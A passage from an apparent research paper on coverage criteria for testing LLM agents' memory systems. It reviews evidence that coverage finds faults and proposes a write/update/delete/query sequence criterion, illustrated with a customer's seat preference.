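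HarnessTester raised coverage more than the other test generators and found more real bugs. It found 43 of 250 bugs that developers had already fixed, compared with two for the best existing tools. A version without the rules about the harness achieved about half the coverage gain and found 15 of the bugs. The rules also made the tests more realistic, so the higher coverage may not be why HarnessTester found more bugs. It still missed most of the 250, even though the generators had been told which functions contained them. On current versions of the agents, it found 88 previously unreported bugs, including one that left a password-like secret readable in a saved history.

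For retrieval, Kim and colleagues report that coverage-guided selection found faults earlier than random selection. A standard score, which is higher when faults appear earlier in the test order, improved by 10% to 25% on the financial collections. On the clinical records, the change ranged from a 3% loss to a 22% gain, depending on the kind of failure. Using a stronger model to write the queries removed the loss. Every method eventually ran all the queries, so they all found the same number of faults.

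The definition of a fault weakens this evidence. Kim and colleagues treat two failures as the same fault if their sets of retrieved chunks overlap by at least 0.8, where overlap is the number of shared chunks divided by the number of distinct chunks across both sets. With three chunks per query, two sets that share two chunks score only 2/4, so any difference between the sets makes them separate faults. A method that looks for new chunks will therefore tend to find new sets early. One badly chosen setting could also cause hundreds of failures that count as hundreds of faults.

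However, in the search experiments with U-Fuzz, one method found twice as many failures as another in one memory system, though both reached nearly the same share of its stored notes. In the skill study, successful runs covered about ten percentage points more of the constraints than failed ones, but this may only be because a run that gets further into its task meets more conditions. The agent with the lowest success rate had the second-highest coverage. Bhardwaj states that higher coverage goes with finding more faults and cites an experiment as confirmation, but the experiment reports token use, cost and response times, not faults.

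A fairer test would insert known faults into a memory system, such as a deletion that removes only the newest record, and compare test suites of equal size that differ in coverage. If the suites differed in size, the larger one would usually have higher coverage and detect more faults.

### A criterion for facts that change

None of the coverage measures built for agents requires a test in which a fact changes and the agent then has to use it. A tester can define a criterion that requires such a test, using four operations on a single fact. A write (W) gives the fact a value when it has none, an update (U) replaces that value, a delete (D) removes it, and a query (Q) makes the agent use it. This criterion is new, and no experiment has yet measured how many faults it finds.

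Take Ana's seat preference and list every valid sequence of four operations that starts with an empty memory and ends with a query. Updates and deletes are valid only while there is a value. That leaves 13 sequences:

WUUQ, WUDQ, WUQQ, WDWQ, WDQQ, WQUQ, WQDQ, WQQQ, QWUQ, QWDQ, QWQQ, QQWQ, QQQQ.

A history covers a sequence if the operations on Ana's seat occur in that order from the start, whatever happens to other facts in between, and the test checks the assistant's behaviour at every query. At 59 runs each, the 13 sequences take 767 runs, compared with 4,779 for the 81 triples. Fewer runs are needed because the 13 leave out sequences that end without a query and sequences that start late in a history.

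Tracing some faults from earlier sections through the list shows where it works:

| Fault | Sequence that exposes it |
|---|---|
| A deletion removes only the newest record | WUDQ |
| The assistant saves "booked an aisle seat, as preferred" after a booking, and a forget request misses that note | WQDQ |
| A deletion marker also blocks the same preference when the customer states it again | WDWQ |
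| The model misses an unusually worded forget request | None, unless the tests vary the wording |
| A remark about a sister in Lisbon pushes the window note out of the search results | None, unless the tests add other facts |
| A nightly job writes a deleted preference back | None, unless the tests let time pass |

"Please forget my seat preference" and "you needn't keep track of where I sit" are paraphrases of the same delete request, so testing either one is enough to cover the sequence, even though the model may delete the preference after the first but not the second. The wording of a preference can also affect its rank in a search. Requiring tests to cover different wordings makes the list of sequences grow quickly, since three wordings for each of four messages give 81 versions of a single sequence.

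Each sequence needs 59 runs anyway, so the tester can vary the wording without adding runs by choosing new wordings at random for each one. As with random histories, this could still miss a rare wording that always fails. There is also no complete list of ways to say something, so a coverage figure for wordings would be a percentage of those the tester had thought of.

*Interference.* In the earlier example, the agent fails on the history "aisle", "window", sister in Lisbon, book, but passes when the sister isn't mentioned. Both histories cover WUQ for the seat, so a test suite can meet that criterion without including the one that fails. The tester could require such cases by adding a second fact before any of the four operations. If the second fact can be unrelated, on a similar subject, or the same preference for another customer, there are $13 \times 4 \times 3 = 156$ cases, which take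 9,204 runs.

Even these may miss the fault if the search returns ten notes instead of two, because one extra note may not push the window note out of the results. The criterion should therefore count a case as covered only if the added facts changed which notes the final query retrieved, or their order. The tester can check this by restoring a snapshot and running the history with and without the added facts.

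The classical criteria break down for stored text. In Chow's machine, the state and the operation determine the transition, so a tester can count what a history covers before running it. With stored text, whether a remark about a sister affects the seat depends on the embeddings and on everything else in the store, so the tester finds out only after running the history. Some cases may also be impossible to cover. If a memory system keeps the seat preference in its own slot and reads it directly, no remark can displace it, and coverage of the interference cases will stay at 0% because of good design.
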